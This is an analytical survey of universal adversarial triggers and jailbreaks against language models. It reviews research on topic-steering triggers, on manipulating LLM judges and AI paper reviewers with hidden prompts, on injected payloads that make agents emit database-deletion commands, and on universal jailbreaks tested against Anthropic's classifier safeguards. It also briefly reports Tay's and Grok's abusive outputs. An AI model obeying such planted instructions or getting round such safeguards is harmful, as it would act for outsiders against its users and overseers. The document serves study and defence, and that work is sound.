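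The first reason is weaker than it sounds, because a universal trigger spares the attacker only the search at the time of the attack. The attacker still has to get the string to the model. Anyone who knows the input in advance can also avoid that search by building an attack for that input beforehand. Mishkin therefore sees the clearest use of universal triggers in cases where the attacker may have access to neither the target model nor the particular input.

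The second reason is that one person with the right skills and hardware could find a trigger that thousands of people who have neither could use. Mishkin, for example, imagines someone posting a GPT-2 trigger on Reddit. Per-input attacks don't spread as easily, because each user would have to run a search on their own request, normally with a copy of the model's weights. However, a clever prompt in plain English spreads just as well as an optimised string, and the developer can also see anything posted publicly.

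### Provoking a bot in public

An attacker can use a bot that posts on social media to spread a message to the bot's audience. With such bots in mind, Heidenreich and Williams (2021), in *The Earth Is Flat and the Sun Is Not a Star*, tested how far triggers could control the topic and stance of GPT-2's text.

They chose four topics: vaccine safety, climate change, the shape of the Earth, and PizzaGate, a debunked conspiracy theory. For each topic they prepared three sets of target sentences, one supporting a claim such as "vaccines are safe", one opposing it and one mixed. They ran the 2019 search until they had 50 different triggers for each set, 600 in all. GPT-2 then wrote 20 samples for every trigger, and the researchers labelled the samples by topic and stance. The ranges in the table cover the three sets.

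| Topic | Samples on topic, average of 50 triggers | Samples on topic, best trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine safety | 83% to 88% | 100% |
| Climate change | 73% to 86% | 100% |
| PizzaGate | 17% to 50% | 50% to 95% |
| Shape of the Earth | 6% to 19% | 55% to 75% |

The triggers controlled the topic well for the two broad subjects but inconsistently for the two fringe ones. The best triggers' scores are probably too high, because Heidenreich and Williams selected each trigger using the same 20 samples they scored it on. A trigger that keeps GPT-2 on topic 88% of the time has about a 1 in 13 chance of scoring 20 out of 20, so we would expect about four perfect scores by luck among 50 such triggers.

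Many triggers also name the topic outright. One that worked for the shape of the Earth was "Historical theories earth sphericalitionally==", and it is unsurprising that a text generator would write about spheres after that. Heidenreich and Williams did not try an ordinary opening sentence on the same subject for comparison, so their experiment does not show whether the search achieved anything that a plain prompt would not.

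The triggers gave much less control over stance. GPT-2's text tended to oppose vaccines and accept human-caused climate change, whichever side the target sentences took. Opposing targets weakened these tendencies but did not reverse them on average. One trigger built from sentences that denied human-caused climate change produced more text accepting it than the best trigger built from sentences that accepted it. On PizzaGate and the shape of the Earth, the stance did follow the target sentences, but GPT-2 stayed on topic too rarely for Heidenreich and Williams to draw broad conclusions.

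Triggers are a poor tool for propaganda because propagandists need text that takes the intended side, and they can always get it by writing it themselves. Heidenreich and Williams worry that people could use triggers to make fringe ideas look more common online, but their results suggest that ordinary writing or prompting would serve that purpose better.

Their other scenario, in which an attacker sends a trigger to a bot that somebody else runs, is harder to dismiss. They compare it with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016. Users got Tay to post racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours. Many of the worst posts came from users who told Tay to repeat after them. These users had written the abuse and could have posted it themselves, but they wanted it to come from Microsoft's bot, and Microsoft had to apologise for it. Tay is therefore good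 evidence that attackers value getting someone else's system to produce the content, but also that they can do so without an optimised string.

More recently, in July 2025, Grok repeatedly used antisemitic language in its replies on X. Musk said this happened because Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", as quoted in Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025). The Grok team later blamed an update that had made the bot susceptible to users' posts, including extremist ones, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Some of the offensive replies were unprompted.

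A nonsense trigger would have one advantage over "repeat after me", which is that the attacker's message contains no abuse. A filter on incoming messages might therefore let it through, and the bot's owner couldn't say that the bot only repeated a user's words. Wallace and colleagues raise the related question of who is responsible if a model produces egregious text in response to seemingly harmless input.

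Universality would help this attacker somewhat, because they write the message to the bot but can't see its standing instructions or the earlier posts it takes into account. A string that works regardless of that hidden text would be especially useful against many bots built on the same model. Against a single bot, the attacker can read each public reply and try again, so trial and error may be enough.

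### When one string costs less than many

Saving effort is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose an attacker can see every input, so that both kinds of attack are possible. Building a universal trigger costs $C$ once, and building a per-input attack costs $c$ each time. The trigger succeeds on a share $p_u$ of inputs and the per-input attack on a share $p_i$. Each success is worth $V$ to the attacker. Over $N$ inputs, the net gains are

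$$\text{universal: } N p_u V - C \qquad\qquad \text{per-input: } N(p_i V - c)$$

Setting the first above the second and solving for $N$ shows that the universal attack earns more when

$$N\ >\ \frac{C}{c-(p_i-p_u)V}$$

provided that the denominator is positive. The denominator is the cost of the search that the attacker saves on each input, minus the value they lose because the shared string fails more often. If it is zero or negative, the attacker never makes up for $C$, however many inputs there are.

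The choice between a universal trigger and tailored attacks depends heavily on how much each success is worth. As an invented example, let $C=500$, $c=2$, $p_u=0.4$, $p_i=0.6$ and $V=5$. The denominator is $2-0.2\times5=1$, so the trigger is the better choice only for more than 500 inputs. If each success is worth 10, the denominator is $2-0.2\times10=0$ and the trigger is never better. The trigger fails more often, and each failure loses more when a success is worth more. On this reasoning, universal triggers suit attacks on many low-value targets, such as spam filters, whereas a wallet holding $200,000 justifies a tailored attack.

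An attacker who can see which inputs the trigger failed on can also use the trigger first and run a new search only for those inputs. The table shows the net gain from each plan. It uses the same invented numbers and assumes that the per-input attack still succeeds 60% of the time on inputs where the trigger failed.

| Plan | $V=5$ | $V=10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Universal trigger only | $2N-500$ | $4N-500$ |
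| Per-input attacks only | $N$ | $4N$ |
| Trigger first, per-input attacks on the failures | $2.6N-500$ | $6.4N-500$ |

The combined plan overtakes per-input attacks at 313 inputs when $V=5$ and at 209 when $V=10$, whereas the trigger alone was never worthwhile at either value. The assumption is generous, though, because an input that resists one attack may well resist another.

Using measured success rates can lower or raise the threshold. With the invented costs and $V=5$, it drops from 500 inputs to about 150 if we use the rates from the GCG experiment on Llama-2, where the shared suffix succeeded more often than individual ones. It rises to about 670 with the rates that Biswas and colleagues measured on Falcon, where shared suffixes succeeded less often. These rates are subject to the weaknesses of the original experiments, so the example shows only that the answer depends heavily on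 the model.

For someone who copies a trigger from a forum, $C$ is close to zero, and $c$ may be prohibitive because they lack the skill, the hardware or the model's weights. They may use the trigger even if it fails most of the time.

The comparison doesn't apply when the attacker can't see the input, as when they plant text for someone else's application to read. A per-input attack is then impossible, so $c$ and $p_i$ drop out of the formula, and a universal trigger is worthwhile once $Np_uV$ exceeds $C$. With the invented numbers, that means more than 250 inputs at $V=5$ and more than 125 at $V=10$, even though at $V=10$ the trigger was never worthwhile when the attacker could see the input. A plain written instruction is still an alternative to an optimised trigger here, because it also requires no knowledge of the input and costs almost nothing to produce.

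### Testing, diagnosis and publicity

Researchers built the triggers described so far, and their reasons for doing so don't depend on whether a criminal would plausibly use them. Mishkin prefers to treat triggers as a way of testing models. She argues that adding six tokens to the end of a Shakespeare play should not lead to hate speech, so a trigger that has this effect demonstrates a failure whether or not anyone would exploit it. She also found that triggers optimised for racist and sexist text often made GPT-2 and GPT-3 write homophobic or ableist text, which a tester would have missed by checking only for the kind of abuse the triggers were optimised to produce. Her post gives no success rates, so it is unclear how often this happened.

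Universality is rarely essential for crime, but it is for diagnosis. An attack tailored to a single review may succeed because of some peculiarity of that review. Wallace and colleagues value triggers as an analysis tool because the same string works in many contexts, which points to a general pattern in the model's behavior. For example, the trigger "nobody" helped confirm that models trained on SNLI rely on telltale words.

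Developers can also train a model on the triggers that defeat it. The 2026 paper *Universal Adversarial Triggers* reports such an attempt on a film-review classifier. The team ran 100 rounds of training in about two hours. In each round, they searched for new triggers, put them in front of training reviews and trained the classifier further. Its accuracy rose from 3% to 49% on reviews with a trigger and from 82% to 84% on ordinary reviews. When the team mixed the original reviews back into the training data, accuracy on reviews with a trigger reached only 33%.

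The team took the improvement as a sign that the weakness came from the dataset, not the model. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because training on new data also changes the model. The repaired classifier still got about half of the attacked reviews wrong, so the method only reduced the weakness.

Heidenreich and Williams propose that outside auditors use triggers to look for unwanted biases and memorised private information. They had some reason to expect private information, because one of their samples contained a link to a private individual's Facebook page even though they had not been trying to generate web addresses. They also suggest sending a trigger to a social media account suspected of being a bot. A person would be confused or ignore the message, but a bot might start arguing that the Earth is flat.

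A user who sends a trigger to an account to test whether it is a bot can't see the bot's instructions and needs the reply to come from the bot itself, so writing the text oneself is no substitute. Heidenreich and Williams call the example somewhat artificial. Even their best flat-Earth trigger kept GPT-2 on topic in only 75% of samples, so an ordinary reply would not prove that the account belonged to a person. The trigger would also have to work on whatever model the bot used.

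Publicity is another motive, both for researchers who want attention for a problem and for people who want to embarrass a developer. The 2019 paper covered several tasks, but Synced based its headline on the racist output, *Nasty Language Processing Textual Triggers Transform Bots Into Bigots* (2019). Racist text written by the researchers themselves would not have been news. A per-input attack could also produce the one striking sample that a headline needs, but a universal trigger lets sceptics check the claim with words they choose. Wallace and colleagues invited readers to do this in a public online demonstration of GPT-2.

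## Where could an outsider plant a trigger in text that someone else's model reads?

An outsider can plant a trigger wherever a model reads text that its operator doesn't control, such as web pages, essays and job applications. Some of these models give the text a label, score or rank, and the outsider wants a more favorable one. Others pass their output to software that executes it, and the outsider wants to control what the software does.

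| What the model does | Who plants the text | What they can't see | What they gain | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters news articles | The article's author | The filter | A larger audience | Readers |
| Answers questions from web pages | The page's owner or an editor | The question and the other pages | A false or vulgar answer in someone else's name | Visitors to the page, the person asking |
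| Grades essays or other models' answers | A student or a developer | The grading model and its instructions | A higher score | A human marker |
| Reviews scientific papers | The paper's author | The reviewer's model and prompt | A better chance of acceptance | Reviewers, organisers, later readers |
| Screens job applications | The applicant | The software and the rival applications | An interview | A recruiter |
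| Runs steps in a larger program | The author of a document the program fetches | The user's request, the system prompt, other tools' results | An action with the user's permissions | Possibly nobody until the damage appears |

Authors, students and job applicants know their own document but not the instructions given to the model that reads it, so a string that works under many instructions is more useful to them than one that works in many documents.

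### Labels and answers

Wallace and colleagues imagined an author adding a sentence to a fake article to fool a news filter, but they never attacked such a filter. Their evidence comes from the three-word triggers for film reviews and from models trained on SNLI. The word "nobody" made one of the SNLI models call almost every entailment pair a contradiction. It also cut accuracy on neutral pairs from 84.6% to 0.5% on one model and from 79.7% to 8.5% on another.

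A system that checks whether a source supports a claim makes the same kind of judgement as an SNLI model. The author of a fake article would gain little from these triggers, because they make a model treat a supported claim as contradicted, while the author needs a contradicted claim to pass as supported. On contradiction pairs, the five best triggers lowered accuracy by only 8 to 19 percentage points on average, depending on the model. The triggers would be more useful to someone who wants to discredit a true claim, but that person would need a way to insert a word into the claim.

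Readers would probably notice three unrelated words at the top of an article, but a shorter trigger might pass for a typing error. One made-up word of four characters lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 89.1% to 51.5% in a stronger film-review model that also reads the individual characters of a word.

The reading-comprehension experiments are closer to a real situation in which someone edits a web page before anyone asks a question about it. Wallace and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model returned the planted phrase exactly. The model they attacked did so for 44.0% of "when" questions, 46.7% of "where," 48.3% of "who" and 31.6% of "why."

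The page's owner can't be sure which part of the page a search system will pass to the model, so the trigger shouldn't depend on its position. Wallace and colleagues optimised their triggers for the start of a paragraph, but many still worked at the end, and the success rate for "why" questions rose to 37.4% there. Word order mattered more than position. Shuffling the words around the planted phrase usually made the trigger much weaker, although the best shuffled versions came close to the original.

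An attacker should expect lower success rates on the open web. In the experiment, the model always read the attacked paragraph, whereas a search system first has to choose that page from many. The attacker also needs a different trigger for each type of question. These triggers are strings of question words and punctuation, which any visitor to the page would find odd.

### Scores and rankings

Many developers now use general-purpose language models as judges, asking them to score texts without training them for that task. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, point out that students could try to cheat such a judge in an exam, and developers could try to inflate their own model's benchmark results. Neither would normally have access to the judge, so Raina and colleagues built their attack phrases on a surrogate, a small open model called FlanT5-xl.

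They start with an empty phrase and add one word at a time. At each step, they try every word from an English word list and keep the one that gives the highest average score:

$$\delta_{l+1}=\arg\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\hat s(x+\delta_{1:l}+\delta)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a text to be judged, $\delta_{1:l}$ is the phrase so far, and $\hat s$ is the judge's score. The search uses the probability of each possible score but doesn't use gradients. For example, if the surrogate splits its probability equally between 3 and 4, $\hat s$ is 3.5. The attacker can therefore detect a word that makes a 4 only slightly more likely. GCG was less effective for this purpose.

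Raina and colleagues attacked two kinds of judge, one that scores each text on its own from 1 to 5 and one that decides which of two texts is better. Their searches for attack phrases used only 40 machine-written summaries and 24 chatbot replies. The table shows the effect of four-word phrases on the surrogate. The researchers found a separate phrase for each entry.

| What the judge assesses | Average score, before and after | Average probability of winning a comparison, before and after |
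|---|---|---|
| Summaries, overall quality | 3.73 → 4.74 | 50% → 51.3% |
| Summaries, consistency | 3.88 → 4.35 | 50% → 57.1% |
| Replies, overall quality | 2.93 → 4.63 | 50% → 53.9% |
| Replies, continuity | 3.02 → 4.32 | 50% → 54.1% |

When the judge scored texts separately, adding four words to a text nearly always ranked it first among its rivals. Judgments that compared two texts were much harder to manipulate. Raina and colleagues suggest that a phrase can raise a single score by making the input unfamiliar to the judge, whereas in a comparison it has to make the judge prefer the attacked text over whatever text it is paired with.

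However, comparing 16 summaries with each other in both orders takes 240 runs of the judge, while scoring them separately takes 16. An examiner with thousands of scripts can't compare every pair, so separate scoring is more tempting even though it is the weaker method.

FlanT5 was a poor judge even without the added phrases. When it scored summaries separately for overall quality, its scores had a rank correlation of only about 0.25 with human ratings. The phrases also raised scores from larger judges, including GPT-3.5, but the effect varied with the judge and the task. The weakness isn't limited to old models, since the *FlipJev* suffixes also worked on a commercial model in 2026.

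An examiner could look for the phrases with a filter that measures perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text a low probability. Raina and colleagues tested such a filter on a set in which half the texts contained an attack phrase. In the best case, it caught 85% of the attacked texts, and 78.5% of the texts it flagged contained the phrase. These figures imply that it also flagged about 23% of the ordinary texts. If 10 students out of 1,000 used the phrase, the same filter would flag eight or nine of them and about 230 honest students. A human marker would then have to read all the flagged scripts to find the cheats.

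### Hidden text in papers and applications

People can read the phrases in these experiments, but an author who submits a PDF can hide text from human readers. Software reads the characters stored in the file, so the model can receive text that people can't see, such as white letters on a white page or letters too small to read. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, notes that job applicants have hidden instructions in their résumés this way, and that researchers have done the same in scientific papers.

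After a newspaper report in July 2025, Lin looked for papers containing instructions to language models that might review them, and found 18 on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers, often before peer review. Ten told the model to write only a positive review, three told it to recommend acceptance, and two did both. The other three gave it a detailed outline listing strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention. These commands are universal triggers in the sense that one fixed string is meant to work for any paper, but people could write them without a model's weights or an automated search.

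Seven of the papers used identical wording, and Lin infers that authors copied the text from one another. That is plausible, but he found the papers by searching for typical phrases, so he would have missed commands with unusual wording. The count is also a poor guide to how common the practice is, because authors can remove the hidden text before they post a paper publicly, and many conference submissions stay private.

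*Publish to Perish* (2025) distinguishes the author's hidden prompt from the reviewing prompt, which the reviewer gives the model. The author has to write the hidden prompt without seeing the reviewing prompt, even though the reviewing prompt can determine whether the attack works. In Lin's tests, hidden prompts had no effect when the reviewing prompt included an explicit request for a negative review or critical comments.

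In a much larger test, Li, Xiong and colleagues (*LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, 2026) put one fixed command at the top of 898 papers from two AI conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, and gave them to 12 models to score. They altered the font so that a person would see something like a copyright notice where the software reads the command. Among papers that had scored below 8 out of 10 without the command, the score rose for about three quarters with Gemini-3-Flash and 68% with GPT-4o-mini, but only 9.5% with GPT-5.4.

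Even the 9.5% may overstate the command's effect on GPT-5.4, because any small change to a paper might move its score, and Li and colleagues report how often scores rose but not how often they fell. The share of low-scoring papers that reached 8 is more informative. It was 1.8% for GPT-5.4 and roughly two thirds for Gemini-3-Flash.

An author gains little from hiding a command in a paper if the reviewing model already gives most papers high scores. Gemini-3-Flash gave 8 or more to about 87% of the ICLR 2025 papers without any hidden text, although the sample included papers that the conference had rejected. The command could raise only the remaining 13% to that level, and it did so for 63% of them, or about 8% of all the papers. For the NeurIPS 2022 papers, which Gemini-3-Flash scored more strictly, the same calculation gives 29%.

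Li and colleagues also varied the attack on Gemini-3-Flash. Putting the command at the end of the paper raised the scores of 91% of low-scoring papers, a higher share than for any other position. Repeating it up to nine times did not consistently help. The wording mattered most, and the strongest wording controlled almost every outcome.

Authors can look for better wording themselves. *Give a Positive Review Only* (2025) compares a fixed command with one that the attacker repeatedly revises after reading reviews written by a surrogate model. The revised command raised scores more reliably. An author can tailor such a command to one paper, so it doesn't have to be universal.

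Some people defend hidden commands as traps for reviewers who let a model do their work. Lin objects that a real trap would use a neutral instruction, while the commands in these papers consistently favoured their authors. The organisers of ICML 2026, another AI conference, later set a neutral trap. For each paper, they picked two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the PDF that told a model to include both in its review (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). The chance of picking any particular pair was below one in ten billion, so a review that contained the right pair almost certainly came from a model.

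In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. The organisers then found both phrases in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, written by people who had agreed not to use a model. Of these reviewers, 398 had submitted papers of their own that depended on their reviewing, and the organisers rejected all 497.

This is unusually good evidence that planted text works outside a laboratory, because the organisers knew neither the reviewers' models nor their prompts. The success rate in actual use is unknown because the organisers could not count the reviewers who removed the instruction or edited the phrases out. The instruction was also harmless. A model that follows an instruction to include two odd phrases may not follow one to change its verdict, so the 80% does not predict how often a cheating author would succeed.

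Hidden text can be detected. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* reports that one researcher found a hidden prompt in the copy of her own paper that the NeurIPS organisers had prepared for reviewers. Lin recommends that journals extract the text stored in a file and compare it with the text that character-recognition software reads from an image of the page. This check should find white text and misleading fonts whatever the hidden words are, so an optimised trigger would be no harder to detect than a plain command. ICLR 2026 treats hidden instructions to models as research misconduct, so the penalty can be severe.

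The check can't find manipulation that uses visible text. *When AI reviews science* (2026) reports that attackers have already exploited real review systems. Its list of possible attacks includes misleading conclusions and text packed with keywords and compliments. A human reviewer can see these but may mistake them for ordinary bad writing.

### A reusable trigger with a replaceable payload

Attackers who want software to act usually need the model to produce specific text, unlike an author who only wants a better review. Suppose an assistant turns a user's request into a database command and returns it in JSON, a format that labels each piece of data so that a program can find it. If the model misplaces a bracket or leaves out a label, the program may find no command to run, so the attack can fail even when the output is close to what the attacker wanted.

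Liang, Li and Yu (2024), in *Universal and Context-Independent Triggers for Precise Control of LLM Outputs*, looked for triggers that make a model produce any text the attacker chooses, word for word. They place the desired output $y$, the payload, between two fixed strings $t_1$ and $t_2$. The model then reads

$$p\ \oplus\ t_1\ \oplus\ y\ \oplus\ t_2\ \oplus\ s$$

where $\oplus$ joins pieces of text, and $p$ and $s$ are everything before and after the injected text, including the system prompt and the user's request. The two fixed strings have roughly the effect of an order to ignore everything else and copy the text between them. An attacker who wants a different output replaces $y$ and keeps $t_1$ and $t_2$.

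Wallace and colleagues had built each reading-comprehension trigger around a single phrase and only afterwards tried others. Liang and colleagues vary both the payload and the surrounding text during the search. Their objective is

$$\min_{t_1,t_2}\ \sum_{(p,s,y)\in D}-\frac{1}{|y|}\log P\big(y\mid p\oplus t_1\oplus y\oplus t_2\oplus s\big)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the payload, so that long payloads don't dominate the sum.

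To create the data $D$, they took ordinary instructions from two public collections and cut each one at a random point in the user's message. The part before the cut, together with the system prompt, became $p$, and the part after it became $s$. The payload was a wrong or irrelevant answer in the right format, or the answer to another instruction. For example, they might cut a translation request partway through the sentence to be translated and insert a recipe as the payload. A trigger that works in thousands of such combinations can't depend on any particular request or output. They converted half of the outputs to JSON, and used 5,000 examples for the search, 1,600 to choose the best trigger and 800 to test it.

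The search uses a version of GCG modified, among other changes, to give extra weight to the least likely token in the payload. The probability of an exact copy is the product of the token probabilities, so a single token with a probability of 0.1 would keep the total below 10%, however reliable the others were. If a model copies each token of a 30-token payload with a probability of 0.99, it copies the whole payload 74% of the time, compared with 21% at 0.95 per token.

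Liang and colleagues built one trigger for Qwen-2-7B and another for Llama-3.1-8B, both small open models. For comparison, they put the same payloads after a handwritten command to ignore other instructions. The table shows how often the output matched the payload exactly.

| Required output | Qwen-2, handwritten | Qwen-2, optimised | Llama-3.1, handwritten | Llama-3.1, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
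| JSON | 23.4% | 72.6% | 23.1% | 54.8% |
| Plain text | 0.0% | 63.1% | 0.8% | 53.4% |
| All | 11.8% | 67.8% | 11.9% | 54.1% |

Liang and colleagues think the handwritten order did better on JSON because a model tends to reuse an answer that is already in the required format. The optimised triggers depended much less on this. They worked at every position in the user's message, with success about ten percentage points higher near the end. But their advantage over handwritten text is probably smaller than the table suggests, because Liang and colleagues tried only one handwritten order, and the tests on paper reviews showed how much the wording of a plain command can matter.

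The triggers worked less well on related models. The Qwen-2 trigger produced exact copies 48.8% of the time on Qwen-2.5-7B and 44.2% on Qwen-2.5-14B, but only 16.8% and 12.9% on two larger Qwen-2 models. The Llama-3.1 trigger's rates on four other Llama models ranged from 13.3% to 41.4%. On three of those four, the optimised trigger produced exact JSON, the format that software most often needs, slightly less often than the handwritten order did. An attacker who knows only the model's family may therefore gain little from the search. Liang and colleagues did not try the triggers on models from other families.

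### From controlled output to action

The value of an exact copy to an attacker depends on where it goes. Liang and colleagues consider three kinds of application. In a simple tool such as a translator, a person reads the output, and the attack usually does little harm unless that person acts on what they read. In a fixed workflow, the output goes straight to another program, possibly without anyone reading it. An agent chooses its own next steps and tools, so an attack could let the attacker choose those steps.

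In one of their test cases, the user asked for customers' names, phone numbers and email addresses, and the model was supposed to turn this request into a database query. The injected payload was a command to delete the last name of every customer with a phone number. The model returned this command exactly, in the JSON format that the application expected. The test had no real database, but if an application had run the command on one, the company would have lost those names. The injected text was also in the middle of the user's own request. A real outsider would need the user to paste in text from elsewhere, or an application that mixes fetched documents into the request.

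A universal trigger may work whatever the system prompt contains, but the attacker still has to fit the payload to the program that receives it. In the database example, the attacker must know the label under which the program looks for a command and the names of the table and its columns. Anyone can look up such details for a widely used open-source agent, but an outsider may have to guess them for a company's private software. Liang and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the attacker already knows the desired output.

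An agent that works in several steps is a harder target. The trigger and the payload stay in the text that the agent reads, so a model that obeys them at the first step may produce the same payload again at the second. The attack therefore works best when a single output, such as a command to send a file, does the harm. If the attacker needs three different outputs in a row and each independently succeeds 54% of the time, the whole sequence succeeds only about 16% of the time. Liang and colleagues tested only single replies, so their results don't show how often a trigger would control a longer task.

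Liang and colleagues placed their triggers only in the user's message, but many agents now receive fetched pages as separate tool results, so the reported success rates may not apply to them. Some agents also ask for permission before they spend money or delete files, which gives the user a chance to notice an action they never requested. Other systems could help the attacker by forcing the model's output into a valid format, so that a misplaced bracket can no longer spoil the attack. The attacker then has to control only the contents of each field, and a plain written instruction may be enough for that.

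## Why would a chatbot user want a universal jailbreak?

A universal jailbreak works on almost every harmful query in a domain, so it is useful to a chatbot user who has many such questions and needs good answers to nearly all of them. A user who wants a single forbidden answer can keep rewording the request until the model answers, and doesn't need wording that works on other requests.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, turn this into a threat model. They worry that a model could help people without scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They argue that a model helps such a person significantly only if its answers are reliable, cover most of the steps and go into detail. Novices usually can't check scientific claims, so they depend on the model being right. A long process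 also raises many separate questions, and general knowledge doesn't explain how to carry out a particular step.

Xander Davies, who leads a team of testers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), makes a similar distinction in the 2025 talk *State of Jailbreaks*. He contrasts a single toxic reply with a "recipe" that a user can apply repeatedly to get harmful and accurate information.

### Why twenty answers are harder to get than one

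Suppose a jailbreak gets a correct and complete answer to any one question with probability $p$. If the questions are independent and the user tries each of them once, the chance of getting all $N$ answers is $p^N$. For twenty questions,

$$0.80^{20}\approx 0.012 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.99^{20}\approx 0.82$$

A jailbreak that works 80% of the time would satisfy someone who wants one answer, but someone with twenty questions would get all the answers only about 1% of the time. A 99% success rate per question raises that chance to 82%. A 50% chance requires about 96.6% per question, which is more than most optimised suffixes achieve. The GCG suffix that succeeded on 84% of new requests to Llama-2 would succeed on twenty in a row about 3% of the time, even if every success were a correct answer.

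Retries help a great deal when the user can see that an attempt has failed. Three tries per question raise the success rate from 80% to 99.2%, and the chance of getting all twenty answers from 1% to 85%. But a novice who recognises a refusal may not recognise a wrong answer. Let $w$ be the probability that an attempt produces a convincing wrong answer. A user who tries again after every refusal and accepts the first answer gets a correct one with probability $p/(p+w)$. The table shows the result for $p=0.8$.

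| Refusals per attempt | Convincing wrong answers per attempt | Chance that all 20 accepted answers are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 100% |
| 19% | 1% | 78% |
| 15% | 5% | 30% |
| 10% | 10% | 9% |
| 0% | 20% | 1% |

An expert would spot many of the wrong answers and ask again. Asking again isn't enough to help a novice, who can't spot them as easily. Novices could compare several answers to the same question, but that works only if the model makes different mistakes each time.

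Some jailbreaks make a model's answers worse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of the hard science questions in a test correctly. When the same questions were put through two attacks of a kind that had beaten Anthropic's earlier safeguards, accuracy fell to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. Because the two attacks reduced accuracy by different amounts, Cunningham and colleagues worry that attackers could find others that reduce it less.

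The formula also treats all questions as equally hard. If a jailbreak succeeds 99% of the time on nineteen questions and 10% of the time on the twentieth, its average success rate is almost 95%, but it succeeds on all twenty only 8% of the time. The user could then look for a separate jailbreak for the hard question instead of one that covers all twenty. Successes may also cluster, for instance if a jailbreak either works throughout a conversation or not at all, in which case the chance of succeeding on every question is higher than $p^N$.

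### Screening the question and the answer

Sharma and colleagues tried to stop universal jailbreaks by running two other models alongside the chatbot. An input classifier checks the user's prompt and can block it. An output classifier checks the reply as the chatbot generates it and can cut it off.

Both classifiers learn from a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content the developers allow or forbid. For chemical weapons, the list allows explanations of school chemistry and forbids instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. A model without safety training writes questions and answers for each category. The developers then have these examples translated, reworded and combined with known jailbreaks, and train the classifiers on them. If a new danger appears, they can change the list and generate new examples.

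The output classifier has to judge a reply before it is complete. Each training example has a label $y$, which is 1 if the whole reply is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The classifier predicts this label after every token, and the main part of its training loss adds up the errors:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} L_{\mathrm{BCE}}\big(y,\ p(y=1\mid x_{1:t})\big)$$

Here $x_{1:t}$ is the first $t$ tokens of a $T$-token reply, and $L_{\mathrm{BCE}}$ (binary cross-entropy) is a penalty that grows as the predicted probability moves away from the label. In use, the system stops the reply as soon as the probability passes a threshold, but some harmful text can get out first. Sharma and colleagues examined about 10,000 replies to jailbreak attempts on a later version and found 117 that the classifier had stopped too late.

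Such a system is harder to attack with an optimised suffix. Even if a GCG suffix makes the chatbot comply, the answer still contains the harmful content, and the output classifier checks it regardless of how the user obtained it. Sharma and colleagues name GCG among the attacks that an output classifier weakens. An attacker has to make the chatbot comply and also keep the classifier from recognising the harmful answer.

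### A reward for breaking the prototype

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype with a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders to report flaws. They ran the bounty through the company HackerOne, invited 405 of 800 applicants, and estimate that 183 actively took part. Participants had to find a strategy that would make a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten questions about the four kinds of weapons. Rewards went up to $15,000, depending on how many questions a report answered.

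An automatic grader compared each answer with what the same model wrote without safeguards. An answer passed if it earned at least half the unguarded model's score for relevant details. None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, although nine passed on more than six. Under a stricter standard, which required about as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report passed on more than five questions, and no participant passed on more than six questions across all their reports.

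The participants put in an estimated 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, hence the paper's figure of more than 3,000. The estimate relies partly on self-reported hours, so it may be too high. Participants had some advantages over a real novice, since they knew how the system was built and, for most of the programme, could resubmit a report once after learning which answers had passed. But the reward gave them no reason to seek more than half the detail, and a determined attacker might work harder.

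The questions varied greatly in difficulty. More than 30 reports answered the easiest one and only four answered the hardest, so an average over all ten would overstate how useful the attacks were to someone who needs every step. Sharma and colleagues also found that the best reports mostly exploited the grader. Some replaced the harmful question with a more innocent one, and others drew out answers that scored points because they were very long.

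One report at first appeared to contain a universal jailbreak because a software fault let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the output classifier had flagged a reply. Sharma and colleagues don't count this against the classifiers, which is fair when judging the method, but the fault would have been just as useful to an attacker as a weakness in the classifiers.

They use the results for a rough model of how much the safeguards reduce harm. A novice has to complete $N$ steps in a row, and succeeds at each with a probability of 95% given a full answer or 50% given half the detail. The unguarded model always gives full answers. For the guarded model, Sharma and colleagues take the record of their best participant, with full answers to 60% of questions, and assume half the detail for the other 40%. The chance of completing one step is then

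$$0.6\times 0.95+0.4\times 0.5=0.77$$

Over 20 steps, the novice succeeds 36% of the time with the unguarded model and 0.5% of the time with the guarded one. Over 50 steps, the chances are about 8% and two in a million, a roughly 36,000-fold reduction. Sharma and colleagues describe this as five orders of magnitude and present it as an illustration. The 95% and 50% are assumptions, and a real novice could recover from some mistakes by asking follow-up questions, which would narrow the gap.

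The main reservation about the bounty result is that the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, so few people would have wanted to use it.

### From the prototype to a usable system

Sharma and colleagues then built a version that refused ordinary requests far less often. They trained its classifiers from a smaller model, wrote a new constitution about chemical weapons and greatly expanded the list of harmless topics. In automated tests, the guarded model refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds not included in the classifiers' training data, compared with 14% without classifiers. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and the system needed 23.7% more computation. No bounty hunters attacked this version, so the low refusal rate on ordinary traffic and the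 bounty result come from different systems.

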